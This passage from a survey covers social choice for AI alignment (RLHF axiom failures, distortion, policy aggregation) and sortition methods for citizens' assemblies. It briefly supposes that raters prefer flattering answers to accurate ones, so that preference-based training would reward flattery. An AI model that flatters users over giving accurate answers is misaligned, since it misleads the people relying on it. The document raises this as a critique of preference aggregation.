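Every comparison splits 60 to 40 in favour of the more detailed answer, so the best fit places B exactly halfway between A and C. A and B differ only in detail, while B and C also differ in politeness. The equal gaps therefore mean that the model gives politeness no weight, although everybody values it. If one new answer is slightly less detailed than another but much more polite, everyone prefers it, yet the model ranks it lower. The full proof adds more answers so that the failure occurs among outputs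 that people have compared.

Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It follows the Copeland ranking as far as a weighted sum of features allows, without overruling a unanimous preference. They prove that no linear rule can satisfy Pareto optimality using only the majority's choice for each pair, so their rule needs more information. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which violates the two axioms less often than the standard method on synthetic and real data.

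The failures depend on the set-up. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and co-authors that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each pair. The theorem of Ge and colleagues shows only that a failure can happen, not how often a large reward model would contradict a unanimous preference.

### How much RLHF can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage in utility instead. They assume each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people answer comparisons with some randomness. A parameter β describes how decisive people are. If a person picks the worst possible output over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

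Even with unlimited data, some loss is unavoidable if each person answers only one comparison. Suppose 19% of people give one answer a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while everyone else gives that answer 0 and the rest 0.1. The 19% almost always choose that answer. The others choose against it only slightly more often than not, but there are more of them, so every comparison splits about evenly. The data therefore can't be used to identify that answer, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other. In the worst case, this ratio is about β/2 for large β, and 2.34 at β = 4.6.

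RLHF can do worse than this floor. If developers place no limit on how far training may change the model, RLHF's distortion at β = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most 5.5. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This happens when most of the comparisons people make involve one output that the original model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but may misjudge the outputs that the model does write.

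Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It trains a policy, without fitting a reward model, so that the policy's outputs win at least half of all comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. This corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, and its distortion matches the floor exactly, with or without the limit on changes. The proof takes one step. The policy wins at least half the time even against the policy with the highest average utility, which limits how much lower its own average utility can be.

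The case against RLHF has since weakened. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab (2026), traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs people compare and those the original model writes. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps the rewards has a distortion of order β, the best possible up to a constant. Developers can therefore avoid much of the danger by collecting comparisons of the model's own outputs. But Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and leave out generalisation, so their framework doesn't cover failures like the one with politeness.

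Average utility can also hide how a minority fares. If A and B are the only possible answers and 51% of comparisons favour A, Nash learning without a limit on changes to the model always gives A. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion guarantees for groups of people.

### Where policy aggregation fits

Policy aggregation starts with a separate, accurate reward function for each person, which these methods would ideally produce. RLHF and Nash learning start with a few comparisons per person and pool them, so the pooled data show how many people preferred an output but usually not which people.

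This rules out the fairness rules that performed best in the warehouse experiment. Suppose one answer is fairly good for everyone, while another is excellent for half the people and poor for the rest. If each person answers one comparison, the votes split evenly, as they would if nobody cared which answer was chosen. A rule that protects the worst-off, such as max-quantile, should choose the first answer, but the votes don't distinguish the two situations. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to identify the types of people and how common each type is. The time people take to answer may also reveal how strongly they feel. So a developer who wants to use the fairness rules from policy aggregation should probably ask each person more questions, even if that means asking fewer people.

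The two approaches also define success differently. Distortion compares total utilities, which requires a common scale, while policy aggregation is designed to avoid choosing one. Ebadian's papers include both approaches, but they don't contradict each other, because a distortion bound applies only once someone has fixed a scale.

Not every disagreement needs a collective decision. The flatmates share one thermostat, but a chatbot can answer Ana and Ben differently. Halpern argues in his thesis that any single model is limited in how well it can represent people who disagree, and he proposes an ensemble of models instead. Policy aggregation is more useful when people must live with the same outcome, as in the flat or the warehouses. However, a model that adapts to each user may reinforce what they already believe.

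### Should preferences decide?

A more basic objection is that preferences may be the wrong thing to aggregate. A comparison records which answer someone picked, but not why, or whether they would still pick it after checking the facts. Suppose every rater prefers a flattering answer to an accurate one. Pareto optimality, the axiom that seems hardest to reject, then requires the reward model to rank the flattering answer higher. Better voting rules can't solve this problem because they would still aggregate the same preferences.

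One reply is to give the model written principles, such as honesty, and train it to follow them. Halpern and colleagues respond that people's views on the principles would then have to be aggregated, because people also disagree about which principles to include and what to do when they conflict. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid social choice, but it doesn't justify voting on individual outputs, and people may judge a principle more carefully than they judge one of two answers. The objection is therefore strongest against the kind of data that RLHF uses. It also applies to policy aggregation, which takes each person's reward function as given and has no way to check whether that person would endorse it on reflection.

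## Choosing a panel by lottery: fairness and representation

RLHF and policy aggregation both start from the preferences people already have, but in a citizens' assembly, a small group drawn by lottery learns about an issue and discusses it before recommending what to do. Selection by lottery, called sortition, goes back to ancient Athens, and organisers in more than 25 countries now use it. An Irish assembly on abortion led to a referendum and then to legalisation. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) mentions climate change and threats from AI as topics for such panels.

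If a panel has *k* seats and the population has *n* people, an equal lottery gives each person a *k*/*n* chance of serving. On average, every group also gets seats in proportion to its size, but a single draw can be far from proportional. In *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?*, Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues (2022) ask whether a lottery that is fair, in the sense of giving everyone an equal chance, also produces panels that resemble the population.

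### Measuring how well a panel represents someone

Suppose a block of flats needs a panel of four, and its twelve residents are aged 20, 21, 22, 30, 32, 34, 40, 43, 46, 70, 71 and 72. Ebadian and colleagues place people in a space, as in metric distortion, but a shorter distance means one person represents another better. In this example the distance is the difference in age, but organisers could combine many traits to measure it.

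The number *q* is how many similar panel members a person wants, and their cost is the distance to their *q*-th closest member. If the panel members are aged 21, 32, 43 and 71, and distance is the difference in age, a 70-year-old has a cost of 1 for *q* = 1, 27 for *q* = 2 and 38 for *q* = 3. If *q* is more than half of the panel size *k*, people want a majority of the panel to be like them, which makes sense if the panel votes.

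The paper adds up everyone's costs and compares the lottery's expected total with the lowest total any panel could achieve. As with distortion, it uses the worst-case ratio between the two.

### When an equal lottery is good enough

If *q* is more than half of *k*, the *q* members closest to one person and the *q* closest to another always overlap. The two people's costs therefore add up to at least the distance between them, whoever is on the panel. This means that even the best panel has an average cost of at least half the average distance between two people. An equal lottery's average cost is at most *k*/(*k* − *q* + 1) times that distance, so its total is at most 2*k*/(*k* − *q* + 1) times the lowest possible. For a panel of 100, this gives:

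| *q* | Equal lottery costs at most | No perfectly fair lottery can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 4 times the lowest total | 1.01 times |
| 75 | 7.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 90 | 18 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 | 200 times | 50 times |

The guarantee is useful for people who want a bare majority but nearly useless for those who want almost everyone on the panel to be like them. Its big advantage is that organisers don't need to know the distances, or even which traits matter.

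For *q* up to half of *k*, there is no such guarantee. Suppose 990 people live in a town and 10 in a village, the panel has 20 seats, and everyone wants ten members from their own place. A panel with ten people from each place has a total cost of zero. Any other panel has a positive cost, which is infinitely worse by this measure, however close the village is to the town. To get the zero-cost panel every time, organisers must always pick all ten villagers, which leaves each townsperson with a chance of about 1% instead of the equal chance of 2%. Ebadian and colleagues prove that, for these values of *k* and *q*, no lottery that gives everyone more than half the equal chance can guarantee any level of representation. In general, the limit is about *q*/*k* of the equal chance.

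The example also shows a weakness of the measure, because the panel with a perfect score gives half its seats to 1% of the people.

The paper's own algorithm, RandomReplace, relaxes the fairness requirement. It starts with a panel that has a low total cost and draws *q* people at random from the population. Each of them who isn't already on the panel replaces one of the *q* panel members closest to them. With *k* seats, everyone has at least *q*/*k* of the chance of selection they would have in an equal lottery. If the starting panel has the lowest possible total cost, the expected total cost of the final panel is at most *q* + 1 times as high. With 20 seats and *q* = 10, everyone has at least half the equal chance, and the expected cost is at most 11 times the lowest. No equally fair method can guarantee less than 5 times the lowest cost in this case. Unlike an equal lottery, RandomReplace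 requires the distances between people.

Ebadian and colleagues tested both methods on a 1994 US census survey and on British answers to the 2018 European Social Survey. They measured distance in 100 ways, each with its own random weights on the traits. The equal lottery's total cost was at most about twice the lowest they could find, except in the US data when *q* was close to *k*. It did well even for *q* below half of *k*, where it has no theoretical guarantee. RandomReplace did better, but only slightly for *q* near *k*/2 or *k*. An equal lottery therefore seems a reasonable choice unless the population contains tight clusters.

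### The core: seats in proportion to size

*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) replaces the total cost with a test that covers every possible group, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. A group that makes up a tenth of the population has a claim to a tenth of the seats. A panel is in the core if no group could use its share of the seats to choose members who would lower the cost for everyone in the group. The ten villagers are only 1% of the population, so they no longer have a claim to half the panel.

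In the block of flats, the three residents in their seventies are a quarter of the population, so they have a claim to one of the four seats. An equal lottery leaves all three out in 126 of the 495 possible panels, or about 25%. For *q* = 1, each of them then has a cost of at least 24, because no panel member is older than 46. If they chose the 71-year-old, their costs would fall to 1, 0 and 1, so a panel without them isn't in the core.

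Ebadian and Micha's algorithm, Fair Greedy Capture, prevents this without lowering anyone's chance of selection. Each resident starts with a probability of 4/12, or one third. The algorithm then grows a circle around every resident at the same speed. Once the unused probabilities in a circle add up to 1, which here takes three people, the algorithm assigns that probability to the circle and reserves one seat for it.

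| Radius | Centre of the circle | Residents who share one seat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21-year-old | 20, 21, 22 |
| 1 year | 71-year-old | 70, 71, 72 |
| 2 years | 32-year-old | 30, 32, 34 |
| 3 years | 43-year-old | 40, 43, 46 |

The algorithm draws one person from each circle. Everyone still has a one-in-three chance, but now every possible panel includes someone in their seventies.

The numbers rarely divide so evenly. With ten residents, each would have a probability of 0.4, so a circle might use all of two people's probability and half of a third person's. The third person could then belong to two circles. The algorithm uses a theorem by Birkhoff to coordinate the draws so that nobody gets two seats and everyone keeps exactly the same chance of selection.

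A panel in the exact core doesn't always exist, so the guarantee is approximate. Whichever panel Fair Greedy Capture draws, no group can use its share of the seats to cut the cost for everyone in the group to less than a sixth of what it is under that panel. This holds for every *q* at once, so organisers needn't decide how many similar panel members people want.

The proof for *q* = 1 is short. Suppose a group large enough for one seat would prefer a certain person, who is at most a distance *r* from each of them. The group's members are then within 2*r* of one another, so by the time the circles reach a radius of 2*r*, at least one circle has captured someone from the group. The panel member from that circle is at most 4*r* from the captured person, who is at most 2*r* from anyone else in the group, so everyone in the group has a panel member within 6*r*.

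No fair lottery can guarantee a factor below 2. An equal lottery can miss a group entirely, so it can't guarantee any finite factor for *q* below *k*, but it achieves a factor of 4 on average over its draws.

The core still doesn't protect every trait. Ebadian and Micha note that a panel of only men could pass the test in a population that is half women, for example if other traits affect the distances more than gender does. They suggest treating each circle as a quota and adding ordinary quotas, such as one for women.

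### How often an equal lottery misses a group

Ebadian and Micha tested panels of 40 on the same two surveys. From the US data, they used sex, race, type of employer, marital status and education. For *q* = 1, 2 and 3, the equal lottery violated the core without limit in 84%, 9% and 36% of 100 draws. In those draws, some group of people with identical traits could have reduced the distance to their representatives to zero. With Fair Greedy Capture, the average violation stayed below a factor of 1.6.

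The paper attributes these failures to one set of traits that about 8.3% of the population share. This can explain the 36%, because a group of that size gets fewer than three of 40 seats in about 34% of draws. But it explains little of the 84% for *q* = 1, because such a group gets no seat in only about 3% of draws. The 84% is probably so high because any group with at least 2.5% of the population has a claim to one seat, and an equal lottery often leaves at least one of several such groups without a seat.

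In the British data, which had about 250 traits, no group with identical traits made up more than 0.2% of the population. The equal lottery had no unlimited violations, and Fair Greedy Capture was better mainly for small *q*. The algorithm's benefit thus depends heavily on which traits organisers use to measure distance, because large groups of people match on a few broad traits but almost no one matches on hundreds.

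### Would the panel decide as the population would?

A panel can resemble the population and still make a different decision than the population would. Caragiannis and colleagues assume that the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members, and they measure the resulting loss by the same ratio as in metric distortion.

Any lottery that gives everyone an equal chance has an expected ratio of at most 3, even with a panel of one. If the panel is drawn by an equal lottery, the ratio approaches 1 as the panel grows, and the panel size needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of options, not the size of the population. The chance that a random panel wrongly prefers a particular bad option falls exponentially as the panel grows, so even with many more options, the panel needs only a few more members to maintain the same accuracy.

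With the constants in the proof, a panel of 93 is enough to guarantee a ratio of at most 2 for 10 options, 120 for 100 options and 150 for 1,000. To guarantee a ratio of 1.1 with 10 options, the proof needs almost 12,000 people, far more than any assembly could seat. As the number of options grows, no selection method can give the same guarantee with substantially fewer people, though real panels may do much better than the worst case. In experiments with the US data and Austrian survey data, the average ratio quickly approached 1 with panels of up to 40.

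An equal lottery can still produce a very bad panel, for instance if all its members happen to love an option that everyone else hates. With at least three seats, no panel that Fair Greedy Capture can select has a ratio above 127. This guarantee is weak, but an equal lottery's worst ratio grows with the population. In the experiments, Fair Greedy Capture also had a lower average ratio and produced fewer very bad panels.

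These results assume that members' preferences stay the same. But assemblies exist partly to let people change their minds, and a panel whose members have changed theirs may rightly disagree with a public that hasn't heard the same evidence.

### Volunteers and quotas

All these guarantees assume that organisers can draw anyone from the population and that everyone they draw will serve. In practice, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains, organisers invite a large random sample and then choose the panel from those who volunteer. The volunteers are not typical of the population, since highly educated people, for example, are usually more willing to take part. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found that the selection methods in use at the time didn't guarantee volunteers any minimum chance of selection.

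Organisers correct the imbalance with quotas, such as 48 to 52 women on a panel of 100. A method that Bailey Flanigan and co-authors published in 2021 meets the quotas while making the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible. The German assembly on nutrition used it. Fair Greedy Capture can work with volunteers too, if organisers build the circles from data on the whole population and then require one volunteer from each. But those data must be detailed, whereas an equal lottery needs none, as *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) points out. Volunteers also no longer have exactly equal chances, because those from under-represented groups need higher ones.

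Quotas can only balance traits that organisers record. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,151 people in the UK which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better. What mattered most was a shared party preference for a general assembly and a similar level of concern about climate change for a climate assembly. In a second survey of 576 people, which listed both traits for each candidate, party mattered most and climate concern came second, ahead of every demographic trait.

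The researchers then drew panels from the first survey's respondents. Panels with quotas for demographics and party reflected the respondents' climate concern no better than panels from an equal lottery. Only a quota for climate concern itself made a substantial difference. Some organisers already use such a quota. For example, organisers of the UK panel in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) selected members partly by climate concern and political views.

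The same surveys give some support to the idea of a representation distance. A single distance, with weights learned from people's choices, predicted new respondents' choices almost as well as a more complex model, though neither fully captured those choices. But the learned weights were far from equal, so the random weights in the earlier experiments probably give too little importance to political views.

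### Members who drop out

A well-chosen panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) used data from 25 assemblies in the US and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education. In the block of flats, if the only panel member in their seventies drops out, the group loses the seat that Fair Greedy Capture reserved for it. A stand-in from the same circle would solve this, but having one for every circle means recruiting a second full panel. Some organisers do this and pay the stand-ins to attend the first day.

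Assos and colleagues reduce the number of stand-ins by estimating each member's chance of leaving and choosing those who can best restore the quotas. When they replayed the actual dropouts from three US assemblies, no method was always best, but the two simpler methods they tested usually did worst.

Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, object that using this approach to choose the panel itself often makes some volunteers certain to be selected, which defeats the purpose of a lottery. Their algorithm chooses a panel that can withstand dropouts, even if the estimates are wrong or people leave for a shared reason, such as bad weather. It also lets organisers set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer. Narrowing this range tends to leave the final panel further from its quotas. Overestimating how wrong the estimates are tends to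 give worse results than underestimating it.

Long-running panels may also find that stand-ins from the first day are no longer available when members leave. The UK energy panel lost members as their circumstances changed, and its organisers used market research recruitment to find seven replacements with the missing traits. Permanent assemblies, such as those in Brussels and Belgium's German-speaking region, can instead draw new panels regularly. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) extends the distance-based approach to a series of panels, so that organisers can assess representation across the series as well as within each panel.
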